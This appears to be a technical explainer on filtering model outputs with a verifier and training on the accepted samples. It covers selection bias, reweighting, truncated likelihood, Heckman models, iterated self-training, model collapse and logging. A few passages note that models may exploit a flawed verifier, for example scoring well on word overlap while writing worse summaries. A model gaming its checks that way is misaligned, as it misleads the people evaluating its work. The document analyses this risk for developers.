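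If every sample for a problem fails, we can only put a lower limit on 1/Z, where Z is the pass rate. After n failures, the 95% upper limit on Z is about 3/n. For 100 failures that limit is about 3%, so 1/Z could be any value above about 33.

### Restoring the mix of problems

If every problem received the same number of draws, weighting each accepted sample by 1/Z(x), the inverse of the problem's acceptance rate, restores the original mix of problems, though the data still contain only accepted outputs. With 1,000 draws on each example problem, about 800 samples pass on Problem A and 100 on Problem B. Weights of 1.25 and 10 bring both totals to 1,000. If the developer instead collected the same number of accepted samples for each problem, the mix is already even and the weights would distort it.

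Weights estimated from only a few draws per problem can be inaccurate. In the earlier pool of 1,000 problems like A and 1,000 like B, with eight draws each, about 430 of the B-like problems have no accepted samples. If the developer uses n/K as the weight, each solved problem gets a total weight of 8 and each unsolved one gets zero, so the B-like problems make up 36% of the weighted data instead of half. With the true weight of 10, the solved B-like problems would compensate for the unsolved ones. A developer can approximate the true weight by grouping problems of similar difficulty and estimating one pass rate per group, as long as the grouping doesn't use the verdicts.

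Another option is to weight each accepted sample by the number of fresh draws it takes to get another passing sample on the same problem. This weight is unbiased because an original draw passes with probability Z and, if it passes, receives an average weight of 1/Z, so every original draw counts for 1 on average.

Weighting becomes unreliable when pass rates are very low, because one accepted sample at a pass rate of 0.005 counts as 200. If the pass rate is zero, there are no accepted samples to weight. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) describes the same limits in drug discovery. Chemists set aside many compounds over safety concerns before testing them, so safety models have few or no results for such compounds. Generative models now propose similar compounds, and reweighting the old results cannot show how safe they are.

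Even a perfect correction for difficulty can leave a bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* measured how often the model GLM-5.3 changed its answer appropriately when someone edited a step in its reasoning. Keeping only the problems the model had originally answered correctly raised this rate by 7.4 percentage points. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of that increase. The rest occurred among problems with the same number of operations, so balancing the data by operation count would not remove it.

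### Why accepted samples don't determine the rejected ones

Let r be any distribution over rejected outputs, and let Z be any pass rate above zero. The base model

p0(y|x) = Z p+(y|x) + (1 − Z) r(y|x)

produces the same accepted data whatever r is. The number of draws reveals Z but nothing about r. On Problem B, the wrong 90% could be a single arithmetic slip repeated every time or thousands of different mistakes.

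Recovery therefore needs an assumption that links rejected outputs to accepted ones. In the earlier example of sound reasoning and recalled answers, the filter removed every solution that had neither. Suppose we know that the two features were independent before filtering. Among accepted solutions with a recalled answer, 40% are sound, and among accepted sound solutions, half have a recalled answer. The filter removed nothing from either group, so these rates are the same as before filtering. Independence then gives the missing solutions a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is correct. If the features were not independent, this calculation would give a wrong answer, and we could not detect the error from the accepted data.

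### The truncated likelihood

The usual way to use such an assumption is to choose a family of distributions p_θ and fit it by maximising the truncated likelihood, which for each accepted sample is

log p_θ(y) − log P_θ(accept)

Here P_θ(accept) is the probability that a sample from p_θ passes the check. The formula is the log-probability of y given that it passed.

Under ordinary maximum likelihood, the absence of rejected outputs counts as evidence that they are rare, so training moves probability onto the accepted region. The second term cancels the benefit of this shift because its gradient is exactly opposite to the gradient of the log pass rate, which MaxRL approximates. The objective then depends only on the relative probabilities of accepted outputs.

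Suppose an instrument measures a quantity that follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but records only positive values. The recorded values have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. With unlimited data, the two methods give:

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Ordinary normal fit | 0.80 | 0.60 | 9% |
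| Truncated normal fit | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The gradient of the truncated likelihood shows how the fit recovers the original:

∇log p_θ(y) − E[ ∇log p_θ(y′) | y′ accepted ]

where y′ is a sample from the current model. Training compares the data with the model's own accepted samples and stops when their relevant averages agree. At the ordinary fit, the model's positive samples have a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.51. The mean is too high and the spread too small, so training lowers the mean and widens the distribution. At mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the positive samples match the data.

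The correction requires far more data than an ordinary fit. With 1,000 recorded values, the truncated estimate of the mean has a standard error of about 0.15, compared with 0.03 for the same number of unfiltered values. Knowing how many values the instrument discarded reduces the error to about 0.028, even though the discarded values remain unknown. Statisticians call data censored when this count is available and truncated when it is missing. A developer who records the number of draws has censored data, which allow the more precise estimate.

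### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a method for cases where selection depends on more than the outcome itself. For example, economists observe wages only for people who have jobs, and whether someone takes a job depends partly on the wage they could earn. The model has two equations:

Selected if w·γ + u > 0

y = f(x) + ε, observed only if selected

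where x and w are known characteristics, γ is a set of coefficients, and u and ε are normally distributed errors with correlation ρ. If u has a standard deviation of 1 and ε has a standard deviation of σ, the average outcome among selected cases is

f(x) + ρσλ(w·γ)

where λ is the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability. In the two-step version of the method, an economist first estimates γ using everyone, including the people with no observed outcome. A regression on the selected cases then includes λ as an extra variable, which absorbs the bias. In the example of positive values, f is 0, ρ and σ are 1, and λ(0) is 0.80, the mean of the recorded values.

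*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) combined this model with neural networks and compared it with weighting. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, Howe measured how often 90% prediction intervals contained the outcome in regions where few cases were selected. Coverage was 64.4% for ordinary networks, 43.1% with weighting by the exact selection probabilities, and 88.9% with the two-step Heckman correction. Weighting restores how often each x appears, but the outcomes observed at each x are still a biased sample.

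The good result depended on an instrument, a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Without one, the coverage of the two-step correction fell to 40.3%. For filtered model outputs, random variation in the verifier, such as a time limit that varied between runs, could serve as an instrument because it would affect which programs passed but not what the model had written.

Correcting for selection has had modest results on real data. Lenders have a similar problem, since they observe repayment only on the loans they grant. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) tested several Heckman models for credit scoring and found that only one outperformed a model that ignored the selection, and only marginally.

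### What the theory guarantees

Statisticians studied truncated data long before machine learning existed. In 1897, Francis Galton analysed the speeds of American trotting horses, using records that included only horses fast enough to qualify for registration. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher later improved the estimates, but their methods were impractical for data with many dimensions.

Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*, gave the first efficient algorithm for estimating a truncated normal distribution in d dimensions. It maximises the truncated likelihood by gradient steps, estimating the second term by drawing from the current model until a sample passes. To reach an error of ε, it needs on the order of d²/ε² accepted samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same as without truncation. The guarantee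 requires that the data are normal before filtering, that the acceptance rate is not negligible (say at least 1%), and that the algorithm can check whether any given point would be accepted, which is possible for a developer who has the verifier.

Someone who receives filtered data without the filter has to recover the original distribution without knowing the acceptance rule. If the rule can be arbitrarily complicated, this is impossible even in one dimension with infinitely many samples, because an intricate enough rule can make samples from one normal distribution look like samples from another. Recovery is easier when the rule is simple. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for cases where the accepted region is a box or lies on one side of a flat boundary. For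 the flat boundary, *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (Liu, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed to the order of d², where d is the dimension, which matches the untruncated case.

Recovering a distribution is much harder without assuming a particular family. In *A Statistical Taylor Theorem and Extrapolation of Truncated Densities*, Daskalakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2021) give the example of densities proportional to e^(−x) and e^|x|. These are identical for negative x, so someone who sees only negative values can't tell whether the density falls or rises for positive x. They prove that recovery is possible if the logarithm of the density is extremely smooth, but their method needs exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows.

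Text is discrete, and the closest theory concerns strings of independent bits. Chauhan and Panageas (2026) show in *Efficient Learning of Truncated Boolean Product Distributions* that recovery is efficient if accepted strings often remain acceptable after one bit changes. The accepted data then contain both versions, and the ratio of their frequencies gives the odds for that bit, as in the example of sound reasoning and recalled answers. If the filter accepts only strings with an even number of ones, changing one bit of an accepted string always leads to rejection, but comparing accepted strings that differ in two bits can still identify the probabilities. When accepted strings differ from one another in at least k places, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially in k.

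That last result is discouraging for proofs and programs, where changing one token often breaks a correct output and two correct outputs may differ in hundreds of places. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because a language model's tokens are not independent, but with dependence there is generally more to estimate.

### Corrections for neural generative models

The most developed correction for generative models is importance weighting with a small unbiased reference set. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019) trains a classifier to distinguish reference examples from biased ones. The classifier's odds estimate how much more common each example should be, and training uses that estimate as the example's weight. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, this reduced dataset bias by an average of up to 34.6% more than the baselines. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased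 Dataset* (2024) describes how to use the same weights for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

These weights work when a type of example is rare in the biased data but not absent. They correct nothing if the verifier always accepts or always rejects a given output. Such filtering leaves the relative probabilities of accepted outputs unchanged, so a perfect classifier would give all accepted samples equal weight, and no weighting can restore the rejected outputs.

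Scientists fitting a model with a few meaningful parameters can instead simulate the selection. In *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) simulate a population, apply the selection process to it, and train a network to infer the population's parameters from the cases that remain. The accuracy of the correction depends on how closely the simulated selection process matches the real one. They applied the method to a coronavirus antibody study in Munich with some missing test results. In simulated versions of the study, it estimated prevalence more accurately than inverse-probability weighting. In the third round of the real study, its prevalence estimate was 5.96%, compared with 6.70% from weighting.

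Little work exists on recovering a language model's unfiltered distribution. Some researchers have trained sequence models with a likelihood renormalised over valid outputs, but for a different purpose. *Constraining Linear-chain CRFs to Regular Languages* (2021) did this for conditional random fields, an older kind of sequence model, when outputs had to follow a fixed pattern. It proved that this training fits the data at least as well as ordinary training followed by a filter at run time.

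*Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim, 2026) applies the idea to the next-token probabilities of language models. At each position, a program analysis rules out invalid tokens, and the loss depends only on the model's relative probabilities for the rest, so the model doesn't have to learn rules that software will enforce anyway. In a small synthetic language, a transformer trained this way came within about 0.0004 nats of the best possible loss with a final hidden layer of width 11. An ordinary model was still 0.054 nats away at width 64.

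Kim's method also shows why the truncated likelihood would not recover a language model's failures. Suppose the valid next tokens are x and y, and x is four times as common in the data. A model that gives x, y and an invalid token probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. A normal distribution has so few parameters that its shape on one side of the cutoff determines its shape on the other, but a large network can fit the accepted data while giving the rejected outputs almost any probability. The probability it gives them depends on its starting point and the details of training.

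### What to log

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by recording a little extra data while they sample. They should record the number of draws and the verdicts for every problem, along with the rule for when to stop drawing. The stopping rule determines whether K/n or L/(T − 1) is the right estimate of the pass rate. They should also record the sampling temperature and the versions of the model and verifier, since changing any of them changes Z.

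It helps to record why each output failed. Dunn and Beltran recommend an audit that counts candidates at every stage and separates safety concerns from other reasons for dropping a compound. For code, the log could separate compilation failures, timeouts and wrong answers, since a timeout may be caused by a busy server rather than a bad program.

Developers should save a random sample of rejected outputs. Suppose they keep 20 of the 900 rejected outputs from 1,000 draws on Problem B. Giving each of these a weight of 45, and each accepted output a weight of 1, provides an unbiased picture of the base model's outputs, and developers can train a model on the weighted data. A sample of 20 is enough to reveal common mistakes, but it would miss an error that makes up 5% of the failures about a third of the time. A random sample of 100 rejected outputs from many problems can be used to estimate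 how common a type of error is, with a margin of about 10 percentage points. Developers must choose which outputs to keep at random, because choosing the interesting failures would introduce another selection bias.

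## Repeating the loop over many rounds

If the verifier is deterministic and the model fits the accepted data exactly, rounds of filtering after the first don't change the model. After the first round the model follows p+, so every sample passes, and conditioning on success again gives p+(y|x) · 1/1 = p+(y|x). On Problem B, 60% of the model's answers are lucky guesses after one exact round, and that share is the same after a hundred.

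Real loops do keep changing, often for the better at first. They change because verdicts may depend on chance, training may fit the accepted data imperfectly, each round has only a finite number of samples, and the verifier makes mistakes. These causes have different effects over many rounds.

### Imperfect fitting

Suppose one round on Problem B raises the pass rate only from 0.1 to 0.4, and the model still writes three lucky guesses for every two sound solutions. The second round then has the same target distribution as the first but more data, because 32 draws now yield about 13 accepted samples instead of three.

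*Is it RL or Data?* measured this benefit on its counting problems. One version of the training drew 192 samples per problem from the base model at once, and another drew 64 per problem in each of three rounds, always from the latest model. With the same total number of draws, the three-round version collected 7,828 accepted samples, compared with 6,653 for the one-round version. Its test accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 66.9%, a difference of 3.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.2). On problems harder than any in training, the difference in accuracy was only 0.3 points.

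Repeating the loop does not correct a lopsided fit. If the model writes the standard solution to Problem A 95% of the time after the first round, the next accepted dataset is also 95% standard, and nothing in later rounds returns the model to 75%. A low sampling temperature increases the imbalance every round. If a single token determines which of the two methods the model uses, a temperature of 0.7 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 4.8 to 1. Training on those samples and repeating the process raises the odds to 9.4 to 1 after two rounds and about 25 to 1 after three, which leaves the unusual solution with a 4% share. A loss function that narrows the model within one round can narrow it again in each later round.

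### Verdicts that depend on chance

When success is partly random, exact conditioning keeps improving the model. Suppose the model makes a single choice, and action a succeeds with probability h(a). Each round multiplies the action's probability by h(a) and renormalises, so after k rounds

p_k(a) ∝ p0(a) h(a)^k

In the earlier example of two programs, one that always passed its tests and one that passed only half the time, the unreliable program's share falls over three rounds from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, where the best action succeeds 90% of the time, one exact round raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, a second to 82%, and a third to 89%. Progress is much slower when the actions are almost equally good. In Russo's two-armed bandit, the policy needs 110 rounds to choose the better arm 90% of the time.

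Repeating the loop can also filter out a verifier's random errors. In the earlier example, the model solved the problem 2% of the time, the verifier had a 5% false-positive rate, and 29% of the accepted outputs were correct. If the verifier's errors are independent each time it checks an output, that share rises to 89% in the second round and 99% in the third. If the verifier instead accepts one particular wrong program every time, h is 1 for that program, and the ratio of its probability to that of a correct program never changes.

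Brun and Sun worked out how many rounds exact conditioning needs. For a single choice, the policy comes within ε of the best achievable success rate after a number of rounds no larger than the smaller of

log((1 − D)/(Dε)) / log E  and  log(1/D)/ε

where D is the base policy's probability of choosing a best action and E is the best action's success rate divided by the second best's. For the two-armed bandit with ε = 0.001, the bound is about 345 rounds, about three times the number actually needed.

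For a series of choices, they assume that later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The number of rounds then grows no faster than 1/ε^p, but p can be very large. If γ is 0.9 and the best action in the least promising state starts with a value of 0.5 on a scale up to 1, their formula gives a p of about 98. A bound that loose is no practical guarantee, although they expect typical problems to converge faster. Text with fixed verdicts needs only one exact round, however many tokens it has.

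The loop can reach only the best policy among actions the base policy already takes, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Language models give every token some probability, so in principle the loop excludes nothing. In the earlier example, the one-in-a-million action always succeeds and the alternatives succeed half the time, so its odds double each round and reach even after about 20 rounds. But this calculation assumes the action's success rate is known, whereas in practice what the loop can learn depends on which actions are sampled. With 10,000 samples, the first round's data would have a 99% chance of containing no example of the action, and a model fitted closely to those data would become even less likely to produce it.

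Drawing fresh samples more often does not necessarily extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Is it RL or Data?*, GRPO sampled from an updated model at each of 300 steps. The trained models solved 95.7% to 96.7% of 100 test problems in 64 attempts, compared with 98.0% for the base model. But the base model's score left so little room for improvement that this test could hardly have detected an expansion.

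### Losing solutions by resampling

The unusual solution makes up a quarter of the accepted distribution for Problem A, but a set of four accepted samples will not include it 32% of the time (0.75⁴). If the model learns exactly the proportions in those four samples and then generates the next four, the unusual solution never returns once it is missing from a round.

The unusual solution can also gain share by chance. Its expected share stays at 25% in every round, because a random sample has, on average, the same proportions as the model it came from. But a share of 0% or 100% can no longer change, so every such loop eventually reaches one or the other. A quarter of the loops end up producing only the unusual solution, and the rest produce only the standard one. Biologists call the same process genetic drift.

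Variety disappears faster when each round has fewer accepted samples. If q is the unusual solution's share and each round has n accepted samples, the expected value of q(1 − q), a measure of variety, is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With four samples, only about 5% of loops still have both solutions after ten rounds. With 100 samples, the expected value of q(1 − q) takes 69 rounds to halve.

A real network loses methods more slowly because it shares parameters across problems, so other problems can keep a method in use. The methods most at risk are those that only a few hard problems require. An average over the dataset can hide the loss. If unusual solutions started as 25% of the solutions to each of 1,000 problems, they could still make up about 25% of the dataset when each problem has only one solution left. Developers should therefore measure variety within each problem.

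### Where a flawed verifier leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a loop with a biased verifier in linear regression, where y equals x·θ* plus random noise and the goal is to estimate θ*. The loop starts with an estimate from a small set of real data. The estimate generates new values of y, the verifier accepts some of them, and a regression on the accepted points gives the next estimate. The verifier has its own idea of the parameters, θc, and accepts a point when

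|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

where r sets how strict the verifier is and σc allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θc and the true θ*.

A version with one parameter shows what happens. Let x always be 1, the true value 0.2, the verifier's centre 0 and the first estimate 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts values between −1 and 1. With unlimited samples, the loop gives:

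| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Share accepted from this estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 68% |

The first round removes most of the error. After that, the estimate passes the truth on its way to the verifier's centre.

This loop does not stop after one round, even though its verdicts are fixed, because the regression cannot represent the accepted data, however much of it there is. All accepted values lie between −1 and 1, but the regression with its new estimate generates values with the full noise again, so some of them fall outside that range.

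Yi and colleagues describe the first round as a trade-off between bias and variance. Filtering reduces the random error in the first estimate that came from its small dataset, but adds the verifier's bias, so the round helps if the bias is small enough and there are enough accepted samples. Over many rounds, the estimate converges to θc if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the end point. That end point is the truth if the verifier is unbiased, but is worse than the first estimate if the verifier is strongly biased. Without a verifier, each round leaves the estimate unchanged on average and only adds noise.

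Yi and colleagues' experiments with generative models partly followed this pattern. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then retrained it on its own images for 40 rounds. A second network judged how real each image looked, and they kept the top 10% for each digit. The generator reached a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17 (lower means closer to real images), compared with 17.56 for the same kind of generator trained on 60,000 real images. But they had trained the judge on those 60,000 images, so the loop passed on information from real data that the generator had never seen. With weaker judges, the gains stopped early or reversed, and without a judge the images deteriorated badly.

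They also fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model, on an eighth of XSUM, a set of news articles with summaries. In each of 15 rounds, they had the model summarise the training articles and kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Test scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, scores fluctuated around the starting score. The verifier and the test used the same measure of word overlap, so the experiment could not have detected the model learning to score well on that measure while writing worse summaries.

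Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied regression with an unbiased verifier, which accepts a generated value if it lies within δ of the correct one. If the generator's noise has standard deviation σ and δ is small enough relative to σ, each round multiplies the squared error left from the first estimate by at most (2/9)(δ/σ)⁴. If δ = σ/2 is small enough, for example, that factor is at most 1/72. Sampling error remains, in proportion to dδσ/m for d parameters and m draws per round. If δ is large compared with σ, the number of rounds needed to reduce the initial error by a fixed proportion grows at least in proportion to (δ/σ)².

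The randomness of the samples therefore matters as well as the verifier. If the model generates nearly the same answer every time, the check mostly selects questions the model already answers well, and the accepted answers contain little that could correct the model. Making the check too strict can also increase error. When Sheen and Zhou trained a model to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are, test error was lowest at an intermediate threshold.

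All these results assume a fixed verifier. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), the model judges its own solutions, which must pass repeated checks of three kinds. One round raised Qwen3-4B's average score on two mathematics competitions by 8.4 points. On programming problems, the model got worse when trained on unfiltered solutions and better when trained on those it had approved. One round cannot show what happens when the updated model becomes the next verifier. The decline in reward accuracy that Pan and colleagues saw with majority voting is a reason to keep the verifier fixed, or at least to audit it after every round.

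### Model collapse

Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on generated data, though researchers have not settled on a formal definition. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) uses the term when a model trained on generated data does worse than the model that generated the data. The paper studies how good a verifier must be to prevent this in a single round.

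Their theory covers classification into two classes. The generator gives a wrong label with probability p, and the verifier keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the trained classifier is always right if

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and always wrong if p is above that threshold. In the earlier notation, φ is 1 − m and ψ is f, and the condition amounts to more than half of the accepted labels being right. A verifier with no false negatives and a 5% false-positive rate can therefore cope with a generator that is wrong up to 95% of the time. The switch is so abrupt because a wrong label always points to the same other class. Wrong proofs and programs can differ from one another, so they need not reinforce a single error in this way.

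In one paper's main experiment, a transformer predicted the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices to within 1% about a fifth of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked predictions did worse than the original. Training only on correct predictions nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model matched the original when the verifier accepted all the correct predictions and roughly half of the wrong ones.

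Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied many rounds of a softer kind of selection. A user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(r(y)), where r(y) is the output's reward. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^(r(y)) and renormalises. After t rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to p0(y)e^(t·r(y)), which is the optimum p_β from earlier with β = 1/t. With the verifier's verdict as the reward, five rounds raise the accepted share on Problem B from 0.1 to 0.94.

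They prove that this loop converges to the base model restricted to its highest-reward outputs. With a pass-or-fail reward, that limit is p+, so both solutions to Problem A keep their original proportions. With a graded score, even a small difference eventually eliminates the lower-scoring solution. If a judge gives the unusual solution 1.0 and the standard one 0.9, the standard solution's lead of 3 to 1 disappears after 11 rounds, and after 50 rounds the unusual solution outnumbers it 50 to 1. A fixed pass mark avoids this when both solutions score above it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* offers another remedy, selecting with several reward functions that represent different preferences.

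The analyses reach different end points mainly because they make different assumptions:

| Analysis | Verifier | Model and data | Rounds | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brun and Sun | Known success rates | Exact fit | Many | Best policy among actions already taken |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Choice by a fixed reward | Exact fit, unlimited data | Many | Base model's highest-reward outputs |
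| Yi and colleagues | Biased | Linear regression, finite data | Many | Verifier's centre |
| Sheen and Zhou | Unbiased, with a tolerance | Linear regression, finite data | One or many | Truth, up to sampling error |
| Feng and colleagues | Fixed error rates | Linear classifier, unlimited data | One | All right or all wrong |

Training a language model on answers that match a key shares features with most of these rows. The verdicts are fixed, as in the pass-or-fail version of Ferbach and colleagues' loop, but the model fits the data imperfectly and the verifier is biased, as in Yi and colleagues' regression. Performance will therefore most likely improve early and then plateau, with a decline if the verifier's errors are easy to exploit.

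### When to stop

A developer cannot use the training verifier to decide when to stop the loop. In the one-parameter example, the acceptance rate kept rising after the estimate had begun to move away from the true value. The developer should score the model on held-out problems with a stricter check, as in an audit, and stop when that score no longer improves.

Gains from a single round are often too small to trust. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that an unchanged model's score could vary by about three points depending on how the evaluation batched the problems. On hard problems, results of rejection-sampling fine-tuning varied by 4 to 8 points across training and data seeds. A two-point gain or loss from one round to the next is therefore weak evidence for deciding whether to continue. Training two or three seeds per round, or comparing models several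 rounds apart, gives clearer evidence.

Further rounds also add little on problems that the model nearly always passes. At a pass rate of 0.98, matching the accepted distribution would raise the log-probability of each accepted solution by only 0.02.

### Restarting from the base model

The most direct evidence for restarting comes from training without a verifier. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (idempotent means that repeating an operation has no further effect), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. When supervised training restarted from the initial model each time, the trait usually stayed constant or faded. The few exceptions were fragile. In one, the trait grew when the first dataset had 24 examples but almost disappeared when it had 26.

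The difference between continuing from the latest model and restarting from the initial one was clearer in preference training with DPO. Each cycle trained the model to prefer the latest model's responses to the initial model's. When training continued, the trait reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting mostly prevented this. The result concerns traits rather than correctness, but it supports restarting in every round, as Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues did.

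Restarting discards changes that have built up in the parameters, but it does not restore anything missing from the data. If the newest model supplies all the training samples and no longer writes the unusual solution, the restarted model won't be trained on that solution either.

### Old data, real data and new problems

Keeping accepted samples from earlier rounds slows this loss. Suppose each round adds four samples to Problem A's pool instead of replacing the previous four, and the model matches the whole pool. The expected value of q(1 − q) then never falls below 64% of its initial value, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool. If each batch replaces the last, the expected value falls to 6% after ten rounds. The pool also keeps early mistakes, so a developer who improves the verifier should rerun it on the old samples.

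Mixing in a fixed set of reference data gives firmer protection. If a fifth of every training set comes from a source where a quarter of the solutions to Problem A are unusual, the unusual solution always makes up at least 5% of the target. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with this mixture the model stays within a bounded KL divergence of the reference distribution, and its average reward still ends up higher than the reference's. The reference can be real data or samples from the initial model. For a developer with a verifier, accepted samples from the base model are a convenient choice because they preserve variety without reintroducing failures.

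Researchers disagree about how much adding real data or keeping old data helps when the training data is unfiltered. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work that finds a substantial share of real data necessary, work in which collapse persists despite real data, and an argument that accumulating old data only delays collapse. With filtering, a good verifier adds information in every round, but old or reference data can correct the verifier's bias only if it comes from a better source.

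New problems add information that more samples on the old ones cannot. Feng and colleagues found that Llama-2 could improve at summarising news by selecting its own most confident summaries, with no outside verifier. They attribute the improvement to the articles, because the summaries covered a much larger set of articles than the model had first trained on. Wu and colleagues also found that new tasks helped more than second solutions to the same tasks. The problems also have to suit the model. The recipe that raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 8.4 points raised the 0.6-billion-parameter version's by 3.2 and the 8-billion version's by 4.6. Lee and Liang suspect that how much a model can learn from a given set of questions depends on its size.

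### Early signs of trouble

The first sign is often that the accepted samples become more similar. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) ran 22 cycles in which language models proposed changes to neural-network designs and a filter removed near-duplicates. Only 8.6% to 14.0% of the designs that had cleared the earlier threshold were new enough to keep. A developer can count the distinct solutions per 100 accepted samples on a fixed set of problems. If this count and pass@k for large k both fall while pass@1 rises, the loop is losing solutions, and the next round should include samples from earlier models.

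A widening gap between pass rates on the training verifier and on the stricter check suggests that the training verifier is the problem instead. More rounds would then make the problem worse, and the developer should read accepted samples from the problems whose pass rates rose fastest.

The style of the outputs can change before the scores do. In one of Roe and colleagues' preference-training runs, sentences had become drastically shorter by the fourth cycle, although coherence scores from a language-model judge had fallen only to a limited extent. Other runs ended in repeated phrases or strings of emojis. Perplexity, a common measure of how predictable text is, can stay low on such text because a model easily predicts the tenth repetition of a phrase from the first nine. Roe and colleagues therefore also computed perplexity on short blocks of text without the preceding context. A developer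 can do this with the base model after each round.
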